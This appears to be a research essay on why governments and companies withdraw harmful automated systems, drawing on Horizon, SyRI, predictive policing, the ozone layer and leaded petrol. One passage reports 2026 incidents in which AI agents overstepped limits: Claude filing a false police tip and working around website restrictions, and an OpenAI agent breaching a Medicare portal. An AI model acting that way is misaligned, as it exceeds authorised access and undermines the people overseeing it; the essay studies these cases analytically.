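Downs noted that conditions are usually much worse before the public takes an interest than when it does. Attention is therefore a poor measure of how serious a problem is, but it can have lasting effects. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that governments were busiest creating and reorganising agencies when public concern was at its peak or just afterwards. Downs's example of such an agency, the Office of Economic Opportunity, closed a few years after Downs's essay appeared, but Head Start, a preschool programme it launched,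 still exists. If a harm never alarms the public, governments may never create an agency to deal with it.

Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, while most people or some powerful group benefit from the arrangements behind them. Robodebt fits this description well. A decline in public knowledge doesn't, because it would affect nearly everybody. Downs's reasoning suggests that people keep paying attention to problems they suffer from themselves, and voters rarely lose interest in inflation, for example. Diffuse harm can therefore hold public attention, but only if people notice it. They have no reminder of their false beliefs comparable to the prices they see every week.

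In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why governments take up a problem at one moment and not another. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his account. He distinguished three "streams" that develop largely separately: problems competing for attention, solutions that people inside and outside government have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who is in power. A policy window is a brief opportunity to bring the streams together, and policy entrepreneurs, who invest time and money in a cause, try to use it. A-level results day opened such a window. That week, the problem was obvious, teachers' grades were available as a solution, and Conservative MPs were rebelling.

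Kingdon thought that statistics often fail to get a problem noticed without "a little push" from a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. This list is so broad that his claim is hard to test. Something newsworthy happens every week, so whenever a minister acts, someone can find an event just before the decision and call it the push.

DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, explain a stricter definition that one of them, the political scientist Thomas Birkland, proposed in 1997. A potential focusing event:

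- is sudden and relatively rare;
- does harm, or reveals that harm could follow;
- affects, or could affect, one place or community in particular;
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

The word "potential" makes the theory testable, because a researcher can pick out an event without knowing what happened next. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but many such events change little. American school shootings do not often change policy, even though they attract enormous attention and the victims are publicly known. The definition also covers an event that hurts nobody, as long as it shows that something worse could happen.

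### Harms that have no event

The literary scholar Rob Nixon (2011), in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, uses "slow violence" for harm that happens gradually and out of sight, such as the build-up of toxic chemicals. People usually think of violence as "event focused, time bound, and body bound", and journalists look for stories with those features, but slow disasters "star nobody". Politicians also have less incentive to address them, because a tax rebate arrives before the next election, while the benefits of cleaner soil may arrive decades after it. Nixon observes that politicians and many voters treat environmental action as "critical yet not urgent".

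A slow harm can even begin with a spectacular event. Nixon describes the nuclear weapons that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands, the largest as powerful as 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. The tests ended in 1958 and the rest of the world largely forgot them, but well into the 1980s islanders were still having babies with deformities so severe that they lived for only a few hours.

Davies (2019), in *Slow violence and toxic geographies*, objects to Nixon's phrase "out of sight" and asks whose sight he means. Davies studied Freetown, a small Louisiana community on an 85-mile stretch of river with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries. Its residents had watched the effects of pollution accumulate for years. Davies concludes that slow violence continues because such people's stories "do not count", not because arresting stories are lacking. This is a good correction to Nixon,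 but it makes slow damage to public knowledge look worse by comparison, because people who have gradually become misinformed may have nothing to report, while Freetown at least has witnesses, even if others ignore them.

Some evidence also suggests that officials respond to slow threats with few victims. DeLeo and colleagues counted how often new infectious diseases came up between 1995 and 2020 in the *New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, which records debates in the US Congress. An increase of about eight human cases of avian flu worldwide in a quarter went with about a third more entries in the *Record*. For COVID-19, about 1.7 million cases went with an increase that DeLeo and colleagues put at almost 70% (converting their coefficient in the usual way would give about 100%). The avian flu outbreak lasted for years and never became a pandemic, yet it led policymakers to revise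 emergency plans and the liability rules for vaccines.

Members of Congress were reacting to the threat of a pandemic, not to eight patients. They knew roughly what one would be like because there had been others, and health agencies were counting the cases. A gradual loss of control over institutions would be much harder to prepare for, since nobody has seen one and there is no agreed way to count its early signs.

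### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu, in British branches around 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run most of these branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed losses that did not exist, the Post Office demanded the money and often accused the sub-postmaster of theft or fraud. Computer Weekly's *Only Government standing in the way of fair compensation for subpostmasters* reports that 736 people were prosecuted on Horizon evidence between 2000 and 2013. The Independent reports the public inquiry's figure of about 1,000 wrongful convictions across the United Kingdom between 1999 and 2015.

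The harm was concentrated on identifiable people, who knew from the start what had happened to them. Many correctly suspected the software because their problems began soon after it arrived. One was Lee Castleton, whose branch in Bridlington showed losses over 12 weeks in 2004. The Post Office demanded £27,000. Castleton refused to pay and went bankrupt, as Thomson (2009) reported in *Bankruptcy, prosecution and disrupted livelihoods*.

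The sub-postmasters were at first isolated from one another. According to *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough*, in the trade magazine Computer Weekly, the Post Office told every sub-postmaster who complained that nobody else had. Alan Bates, who had lost a Post Office contract in 2003, wrote to Computer Weekly. According to an account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the magazine found it hard to do much with one person's story. An editor remembered the letter when Castleton got in touch in 2008 with a similar story. Rebecca Thomson's article, published in May 2009, described seven cases.

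The article helped the victims find one another, and they formed an action group that September. But national newspapers were slow to take an interest. The satirical magazine Private Eye took up the story in 2011. The sub-postmasters' existing national federation should have spared them from organising from nothing, but it was still calling Horizon "robust" in 2015, according to Communications of the ACM.

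Bates and more than 500 others eventually sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that, despite the Post Office's denials, Horizon had contained errors that could cause false shortfalls. Even so, convicted sub-postmasters generally had to appeal one by one, and by the start of 2024 the courts had cleared fewer than 100 of them.

ITV broadcast a four-part drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, in the first week of January 2024. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear the victims as a group. Parliament passed it in May, quashing convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own version soon afterwards. Ministers accepted that this might clear a few people who had stolen money.

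The victims had been identifiable for about 20 years, so their identifiability cannot explain why Parliament acted in 2024. The drama explains the timing much better, but it was an unusual focusing event. A public inquiry was already hearing evidence, so the drama revealed little that officials did not know. It fits Kingdon's idea of a "powerful symbol" better than Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

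The drama probably would not have worked much earlier. In 2009 a drama about innocent sub-postmasters would have contradicted hundreds of criminal convictions, and the Post Office could have said that its makers had been taken in by thieves. Davies's point about stories that do not count applies here. The sub-postmasters had done most of the work before the drama aired, by organising and suing, and the High Court ruling they won made them believable. The government also had to hold an election within about a year.

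The Horizon scandal received a lot of attention, but Parliament responded by clearing the sub-postmasters, not by withdrawing the system. Branches were still using a later version of Horizon when the law passed.

Publicity brought more victims forward. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded in July 2025 that many thousands of people had been wrongly held responsible for losses. By then more than 10,000 people were seeking redress, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*. Most of them had never been prosecuted.

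### Responses to events that hurt few people

Hundreds of identifiable victims waited a long time for institutions to respond. Oregon provides an example of how quickly institutions respond to an event when hardly anyone can claim to be a victim. The state used a tool to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse social workers should investigate.

In April 2022 the Associated Press reported that a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. That tool had inspired a similar one in Oregon, and about two weeks after the report, Oregon's Department of Human Services told its staff that they would stop using theirs at the end of June. An Oregon family that received a visit because of a high score would probably never have known the reason.

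The timing suggests that the story mattered, but two weeks is a short time to choose a replacement, so the department may already have been planning the change. Officials said the decision followed extensive analysis and would reduce racial disparities, and a spokesman declined to give the Associated Press further details. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a study of 40 campaigns against algorithms, that public records often leave this sort of doubt.

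Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

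Anthropic disclosed a wider set of cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

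The Australian government reacted similarly after an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

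These incidents drew a response without sympathetic victims. Each had a date, a known system and an obvious breach of a boundary, and each raised the possibility that a more capable agent might do something worse. People could see what had gone wrong without comparing rates of harm. But the public reacted after somebody disclosed the incidents, months after the agents had acted. If the companies had never found out or had kept quiet, the public might not have reacted at all.

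Anthropic's decision is weak evidence against the strong claim that only identifiable victims lead to reversals. The company suspended an existing practice even though no one had come forward with an injury. However, Claude stayed in use, and a company gives up much less by changing its own tests than by withdrawing a product. The Australian response was mostly a promise of future rules.

### Who would make a hook for a slow trend

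Campaigners can often create an event instead of waiting for one. Nixon gives several examples in Nieman Storyboard's *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*, including Josh Fox's documentary *Gasland*, about fracking, which extracts gas by forcing treated water into rock. Contaminated groundwater is difficult to film, so Fox asked homeowners to hold a lighter to their kitchen taps, and the water caught fire.

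The scene made a slow problem memorable but did not establish its cause. Colorado's oil and gas regulator had investigated three of the households in the film and found that gas development was partly responsible in one case and had nothing to do with the other two. A vivid news hook can lead people to blame the wrong thing, and an operator can then use the mistake to discredit the whole complaint.

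Court rulings and dramas are also hard to produce without particular people. A court usually needs a plaintiff with standing, and the Post Office drama centred on Alan Bates. These hooks are therefore least available for harms without identifiable victims, which need them most.

Audits and data releases are more promising because they don't require an identifiable victim. DeLeo and colleagues observe that during the pandemic, people paid less attention to individual cases than to milestones such as the first 100,000 deaths. A count can become news when it passes a round number, but only if someone has been collecting the data.

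Suppose a statistical office asks the public the same 20 factual questions every year, and the average score falls by 0.2 each time. If the average starts at 12, it will be 10 after ten years and drop below half marks a year later, which would make a good headline. Few newspapers would print the earlier results, because each change would be so small that it might be a sampling error. The headline would depend on the office having started the survey more than a decade before, when nobody had a special reason to pay for it.

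It is not obvious who would do this. AI companies hold much of the relevant data, but the incident-reporting laws require them to report events, not trends. A government may not want to publish evidence that citizens have become less informed during its term. Academics could run the survey if someone kept funding it. Regulators also tend to respond to events. The European Commission opened its election proceedings against TikTok soon after the Romanian court annulled the election, but an inquiry that begins with one election is likely to focus on it.

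A determined individual can sometimes draw public attention to a slow harm. In 1962 Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* alerted an international public to the slow and indiscriminate damage done by the pesticide DDT. Carson did not need a court case or a sudden disaster, but she could write about dead birds and chemical residues. Bates campaigned for two decades, sustained by a lost contract and the existence of other victims. Somebody trying to draw attention to a slow decline in public knowledge would have to be as persistent with much less to point to, and would have to compete for coverage with stories about AI agents breaking into government websites.

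## Reversals that had no identified victim

The reversals involving TikTok Lite's rewards and Anthropic's internet access in its own tests were imperfect counterexamples to the claim that systems are withdrawn only when they harm identifiable people. Public services offer better candidates, because governments have dropped policing, tax and benefit systems they already relied on.

### What a single case can settle

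On the strong reading of the argument, a system is withdrawn only if it has harmed an identifiable person. Only withdrawn systems can be counterexamples, because the strong reading makes no prediction about systems that stayed in use.

They matter a great deal to the weak reading, that victims make a reversal more likely. Say that a researcher finds 30 withdrawn systems and that 20 of them had identified victims, so the odds of a victim are 2 to 1. The researcher then has to compare this with the odds among all harmful systems, including those nobody withdrew:

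withdrawal rate with victims ÷ withdrawal rate without victims = odds of a victim among withdrawn systems ÷ odds of a victim among all harmful systems

With invented totals, the answer could go either way:

- If 100 of 300 harmful systems had victims, the odds among all systems are 1 to 2, and the ratio is 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4. The authorities withdrew 20% of the systems with victims and 5% of the others.
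- If 240 of the 300 had victims, the odds are 4 to 1, and the ratio is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The authorities withdrew about 8% of the systems with victims and 17% of the others.

The same 30 withdrawals could therefore mean that having an identified victim makes a reversal four times as likely or half as likely. Either conclusion also assumes that the harms were otherwise similar.

An account of a withdrawn system may mention no victim because nobody had identified one, or because the writer left the victim out. The most convincing counterexamples are therefore cases in which the decision-makers gave reasons that did not depend on a victim.

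### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 cases in which governments, or occasionally their suppliers, paused or cancelled an automated system or banned a type of system. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and official documents. Their data covers Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States up to September 2020. They studied 12 of the cases in more detail and interviewed 23 people.

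Governments cancelled three of the systems during development, nine after a pilot or test, and 31 that were already in use. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. Only the 31 count as reversals, and the other 30 cases were early cancellations. This distinction is not exact, because some police forces may have tried facial recognition before their city banned it.

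The researchers also recorded what had influenced each decision:

| Factor | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
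| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

These counts add up to 147 because most cases involved more than one factor. The most common factor was official doubt about whether the system worked, which officials can have without knowing of any victims, though complaints from victims could have caused some of those doubts. "Legal action" includes city council bans as well as lawsuits, and nine of the 19 cases involved such a ban.

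Outside pressure was common when a system was already in use. Of those 31 systems, 17 had attracted investigative or critical media coverage, and a government review or legal challenge had helped to stop 18. But the researchers recorded no such coverage for 14 of the systems, and no review or legal challenge for 13.

Redden and colleagues did not count how many systems had identified victims, and they looked only for systems that somebody had stopped, so their figures cannot show how much having an identified victim raises the chance that a system is withdrawn. Their method probably also missed some quieter cases, since a scandal leaves more of a public record than a decision not to renew a contract. Two British councils are in the collection only because people there gave anonymous interviews for another of the lab's projects. Most of the governments in the study published no register of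 their automated systems, so nobody could easily have compiled the full list that the calculation above requires.

### Systems that disappointed their owners

In 2013, Kent Police became the first British force to use predictive policing when it introduced PredPol, software that forecasts where crimes are likely. It dropped the software in 2018. The force said that PredPol had a good record of predicting where crimes would happen, but that it was harder to show that the predictions had reduced crime. It also wanted to stop paying a licence fee.

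In October 2014, Bristol City Council began using a tool that rated benefit claims as low, medium or high risk, so that staff could concentrate their checks on the riskiest. The supplier kept the reasons for the ratings secret, even from the council. The council stopped using the tool in September 2020, saying that it had saved less work than expected and had found "very few fraudulent cases". Some honest claimants may well have faced extra checks because the tool rated their claims as risky, but the council did not mention them when it explained its decision.

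North Tyneside Council dropped the same kind of tool in 2019 because it often rated low-risk claims as high-risk, which delayed payments to an unknown number of people. This is a weaker counterexample than Bristol because staff could presumably have identified some of those people.

Denmark's tax authority withdrew a debt-collection system whose recorded losses fell on the public as a whole. It introduced the system, EFI, across the country in 2013 and shut it down two years later, after an official review found it so flawed and complex that repairs would be extremely difficult. EFI had cost the state billions of kroner in debts that expired or went uncollected. That loss was spread across all taxpayers, and debtors whose debts had expired had no reason to complain. EFI also had legal flaws that might have wronged some individuals.

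These cases count heavily against the strong reading, but they are limited evidence about gradual harm because the organisation that could withdraw the system also bore the cost of its failure. Kent Police was paying for software that it could not show to be useful, and the Danish tax authority was failing to collect money, so both had a reason to act without a victim. A company whose popular chatbot slowly misinforms the public has no such reason, because the chatbot is still attracting customers, which is what the company wants it to do.

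The police in Baden-Württemberg, a German state, did more than Kent Police to find out whether their software worked. From 2015 they tested PRECOBS in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. PRECOBS uses recent burglaries to predict where the next will happen, because one burglary is often soon followed by others nearby. The police treated the project as research from the start and asked the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law to evaluate it.

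The institute found that the software's effect on burglaries was disappointing and that its usefulness varied widely between areas. The police added that it covered only certain kinds of professional burglary. In 2019 they stopped using it and decided the resources would do more good elsewhere.

If PRECOBS did harm by sending patrols to the wrong streets, its victims cannot be identified. A family whose home was burgled could not have known whether a patrol would otherwise have come past. The police stopped using it anyway, because they had arranged in advance for somebody to measure the results. However, Redden and colleagues say the state never implemented the system, so this was an early cancellation after an unusually long pilot and cannot refute a claim about reversals.

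Testing also stopped a British tool for predicting gun and knife crime before any police force used it in active policing, so it had no identified victims. Its developers had claimed an accuracy of up to 75%, but West Midlands Police found that it was right only 14% to 19% of the time in the force's area. In August 2020, the force's ethics committee rejected a proposal to continue the work.

### SyRI

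A system that served its owner's purposes but may have harmed other people is a stronger test of the argument. The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) to look for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud.

SyRI had a legal basis from January 2014. According to The Correspondent, the parliament building was nearly empty when the vote took place, and parliament passed the law despite critical advice from the Council of State and the data protection authority. The system worked as follows:

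1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax office, asked the minister of social affairs to run a project.
2. A government agency linked their files on the people concerned, replacing names with pseudonyms. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing.
3. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less common signs. A sign might be that two people claimed benefits from different addresses but seemed to live together.
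4. If the points reached a fixed threshold, inspectors looked at the case and decided whether to issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating.

The minister could keep a risk report for up to two years. Nobody had to tell the person it concerned, although people could ask whether they were in the register. By the time of the judgment, the government had run five projects under the law, all in what it called problem districts. The Correspondent reports that SyRI examined 12,000 addresses in two Rotterdam neighbourhoods and marked 1,263 as suspicious. A resident who had heard about the project would have known only that roughly one address in ten was on the list.

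Five organisations and two writers, Maxim Februari and Tommy Wieringa, sued the state in March 2018. In its judgment of 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) let four of the organisations proceed: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, a civil rights platform, the campaign group Privacy First and a body that protects the privacy of psychotherapy patients. It turned away a national council of benefit clients because the council was not a legal person. The country's largest trade union federation, the FNV, supported the case without making claims of its own.

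The court also declared the claims of Februari and Wieringa inadmissible. They argued that SyRI could target anyone, but gave no facts to suggest that it had processed their own data. They were the only individuals in the case, so the court ruled on SyRI without anyone having shown that it had harmed them. This was possible because Dutch law lets organisations sue in the general interest.

The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, and they did not require proof that SyRI was effective. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights also requires a law that interferes with private life to strike a fair balance between that interference and its aim. The court found that the SyRI law did not, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked.

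The government had refused to reveal the risk model or its warning signs, on the grounds that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but the court could not confirm this or tell whether the system treated people as suspicious because they were poor or had an immigrant background. Someone named in a risk report would have found it hard to defend themselves without knowing how the system had reached its result. The public bodies in each project also decided for themselves which data they needed, and no independent body reviewed the whole project in advance.

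The court declared that the parts of the law on SyRI had no binding effect. It did not order the government to publish its risk models or to destroy the data it had collected.

The court held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, and that the law did not protect people well enough against mistakes and abuse. Johnson and colleagues say the algorithm falsely predicted that thousands of people on low incomes had committed benefits fraud, but the court's assessment contains no such finding.

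SyRI's secrecy helps to explain why no victim appeared in the case, since most people did not know that the government had analysed their data. Secrecy was also the main reason the law failed in court. Private tribunal hearings had helped to keep Robodebt running, but the Dutch claimants could use secrecy as an argument against the government because human rights law already required the state to show that it had adequate safeguards.

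SyRI did have identifiable victims, even though nobody had identified them. Somebody in Rotterdam could have asked to see the register, found a risk report and complained. A defender of the strong reading could therefore count SyRI as a case with victims, but then the claim that victims are necessary would no longer explain how they cause reversals. Victims are supposed to cause them by complaining, suing or appearing in the news. People who do not know that they are victims cannot do any of these things, and nobody else can do them in their name.

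Poland provides a similar case to SyRI. In 2014 it began sorting every registered unemployed person into one of three categories, which determined what help they could receive. Civil society groups and the data protection authority objected, the national audit office criticized the system, and the country's Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that the system breached the constitution, and the government ended it in 2019. Redden and colleagues name no individual victim in their account, but jobseekers may have complained to the commissioner privately, so SyRI is the better-documented counterexample.

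### Whether victims make a reversal faster

The Dutch courts and government took less than two years to deal with SyRI once the claimants had sued. But campaigners had been discussing the system since 2014, so the whole effort took about six years. The childcare benefits scandal, which had thousands of identifiable victims, took nearly seven years to bring down the government. This doesn't suggest that victims made the Dutch state act faster, but it is only one pair of cases, and the childcare benefits were worth far more money to both sides.

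Johnson and colleagues offer a broader comparison. They studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, of which 24 had succeeded and 16 had not, and divided the typical campaign into six phases:

1. **Discovery:** people learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics test it or investigate how its owner designed it.
3. **Dissemination:** they publicise what they have found.
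4. **Dialogue:** the owner responds, or refuses to.
5. **Decision:** the owner or a public authority repairs the algorithm, abandons it or leaves it alone.
6. **Death:** the owner stops using it, and people may seek compensation for past harm.

None of the six campaign phases requires an identified victim, and campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones. The first phase can begin with news that an algorithm exists. In Pittsburgh, the city had experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers had developed the software, then obtained records showing that the city had not properly consulted the communities it was policing. A local task force raised concerns about racial bias, and the mayor paused the project in December 2019. The campaign mainly objected to secrecy and the risk of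 bias.

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a product's users are more likely to realise that an algorithm is involved and find it easier to resist. When Twitter users began to investigate whether the site's picture-cropping software was racially biased, the company immediately promised to work on the problem and later stopped using the software.

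This gives the weak reading some support, because awareness is one of the things that leads an injured person to complain. But products are also often easier to remove than government systems, and their owners may worry more about losing customers. The study also found that an algorithm was harder to abandon when other work depended on it. After courts ruled against systems for allocating care, officials had to quickly create a new process and train people to assess patients.

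The study's figures cannot separate these effects. It is a thematic analysis, in which the researchers read about each case and looked for recurring patterns. They preferred cases with plenty of public documentation and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes, so their 24 successes out of 40 do not mean that 60% of such campaigns succeed. The 24 include plans that nobody carried out, and the researchers counted PredPol as abandoned even though dozens of American cities had contracts for it.

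Owners chose to withdraw most of the algorithms that were abandoned. Decisions by courts and regulators took much longer, often several years. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's formula for disability care budgets spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement. Perhaps identified victims matter most when an owner refuses to withdraw a system, because someone then has to sustain a long challenge. The SyRI case shows that organisations can sometimes take on that role if they have money, willing lawyers and a right to sue.

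### Whether the victims were easy to imagine

A better defence of the argument is that SyRI still acted on individuals. People could picture an innocent person on a secret list of suspects without meeting a victim. The campaigners tried to encourage this. They joked that they should be able to explain the problem to your mother-in-law, and they recruited Februari and Wieringa partly because celebrities could make an abstract system interesting. On a talk show, Wieringa asked people with nothing to hide about their last test for a sexually transmitted disease.

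In June 2019 the FNV met about 80 residents of the two Rotterdam neighbourhoods, some of whom later gave the mayor a book about corruption among politicians and businesspeople. On 2 July the mayor called SyRI "a Moloch of bureaucracy" and ended the city's project, seven months before the judgment. The residents knew that the government had singled out their neighbourhoods, whether or not their own addresses were on the list, so the local decision is a weaker counterexample than the national one.

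American campaigners against facial recognition deliberately produced identifiable people whom the software had misidentified. In August 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of California state lawmakers through facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 26 of them with people in arrest photographs. The police had not arrested any of the lawmakers, but the test made it easy for them to imagine being arrested. One of the 26, Phil Ting, was the sponsor of a bill to keep the technology out of police body cameras for three years, which became law that October.

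So imaginable victims may well help a campaign. But if the argument requires only that somebody can imagine a victim, it becomes much weaker when applied to gradual harm. People can easily imagine a voter whom a chatbot has misled, or a student who never learns to write because software does it.

The defence is stronger if it is about rights. The European Convention protects each person's private life, and SyRI interfered with it, so the court could ask whether the law gave people enough protection without identifying anyone who had been hurt. Citizens have no comparable right to live in a well-informed country. A judge would have a much weaker legal basis for acting against a slow loss of public knowledge, even if organisations could bring the case.

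The other objection is that governments stopped many of the systems early. They did so in 30 of the 61 cases in the Data Justice Lab's collection, which is a good reason to leave those cases out of the test. But a system cancelled early can still have identifiable victims. In Boston, an algorithm produced a new school timetable that would have saved money on buses and shared the most convenient start times more fairly. Parents could see exactly how it would disrupt their own families, and their protests stopped it before it took effect.

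But the objection does not apply to SyRI, EFI or the tools in Kent and Bristol, which were all in use. These cases are enough to reject the strong reading. They do not show that governments can easily give up a system they depend on, since Kent Police could go back to planning patrols without PredPol and SyRI had run only five projects in six years.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Authorities do withdraw systems that have no identified victim if the system fails its owner, as in Denmark, or threatens a right that belongs to individuals, as in the Netherlands. A system that slowly erodes public knowledge might do neither, so it might not be withdrawn. Refuting this version would require a case where authorities withdrew a system because it harmed a shared good, even though whoever caused the harm was profiting from it, as polluters often do.

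## Diffuse harms corrected through measurement

Governments eventually got rid of leaded petrol and the gases that thin the ozone layer, even though chemical companies were earning a great deal from both. These pollutants damaged a shared good and harmed large populations, but very few of the people affected could know that they were victims. Neither product was an automated system, so these are not reversals in the sense used so far, but they do test the premise that only harm to identifiable people leads to withdrawal.

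### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use in the 1930s in products such as refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. They were cheap, stable and non-toxic. Nobody considered what they might do high in the atmosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer.

Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, describes how scientists discovered the danger. In 1973 two researchers studying the exhaust of NASA's rockets proposed that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades, but there seemed to be very little chlorine at that height. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified a source:

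1. CFCs do not break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, so they drift slowly up to the stratosphere.
2. Radiation there eventually breaks them apart and releases chlorine.
3. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.
4. More ultraviolet radiation then reaches the ground.

At this point the harm was only a prediction. Even in the mid-1980s, thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. European manufacturers and their governments opposed controls. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls finding an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company.

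In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but no controls. Two months later British scientists published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica showing that ozone there in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic to believe, and no model had predicted it. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect before it crossed an unknown threshold and the ozone collapsed.

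Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals later fell by more than 95%.

### The hole and the cancers

The "ozone hole" is a region where ozone is low but still present, and nobody would have known it was there without instruments. *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026) explains that scientists draw its edge where the amount of ozone overhead falls below 220 Dobson units. According to the American weather agency NOAA (2026), 100 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick if compressed to standard temperature and pressure. The hole seems well suited to news coverage because it had a date and a frightening name, and people could see it on a map, but its discovery depended on measurement.

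Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole contributed to the treaty. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says that its discovery "spurred on" governments to adopt controls. Benedick says that during the talks most scientists considered it an anomaly, possibly with natural causes. He has some reason to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight, but the dates partly support him. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out that, before the Antarctic paper appeared, the Vienna Convention had already given the UN the power to start negotiations. Both accounts could be right, since a finding may alarm politicians before their scientific advisers are willing to rely on it.

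The ozone hole had a clearer effect on policy after the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were responsible for the hole, and governments then strengthened the treaty, expanding its list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. Scientists' measurements had made the hole news, even though Antarctica has no permanent residents to complain.

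People could easily picture a skin cancer patient, but no patient could have shown that CFCs were to blame, because ordinary sunlight causes skin cancer too. Most of the predicted cases were also decades away. American officials included them in a cost-benefit analysis, which gives statistical victims the same weight as named ones. Sunstein argues that this analysis explains American support for the treaty. The projected benefits to Americans so far exceeded the costs that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) reports Sunstein's later claim that President Reagan thought the avoided cancers alone justified action.

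Companies that could sell substitutes for CFCs also had a concentrated interest in ending the diffuse harm CFCs caused. American firms led the development of these substitutes, and Falkner (2005) considers businesses that favoured regulation a key factor in the treaty's success.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors chose an additive called tetraethyl lead to stop its engines "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Needleman and Gee tell the history in detail in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Herbert Needleman was one of the main scientists in the later dispute, so their account of the industry's behaviour comes partly from an opponent of the industry.

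Leaded petrol had identifiable victims at first. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within about a week, and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more workers had died at other plants. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Mad gas claims third victim", and New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. In May 1925 the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

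The suspension did not last. The companies said that the workers had been careless and that conditions in the streets were nothing like those in the factories. The committee spent seven months studying 252 people, most of whom worked with cars or petrol, and found no good grounds for a ban. It asked for longer studies, but the US Public Health Service never carried them out. Identifiable victims had drawn attention to the danger to workers, but their cases could not show how small doses affected everybody else.

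In 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost universal "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". For the next 40 years, the industry conducted and funded all the research on the additive.

Its leading expert, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead was natural and harmless at that level. Critics objected that everyone in the factory was breathing the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too.

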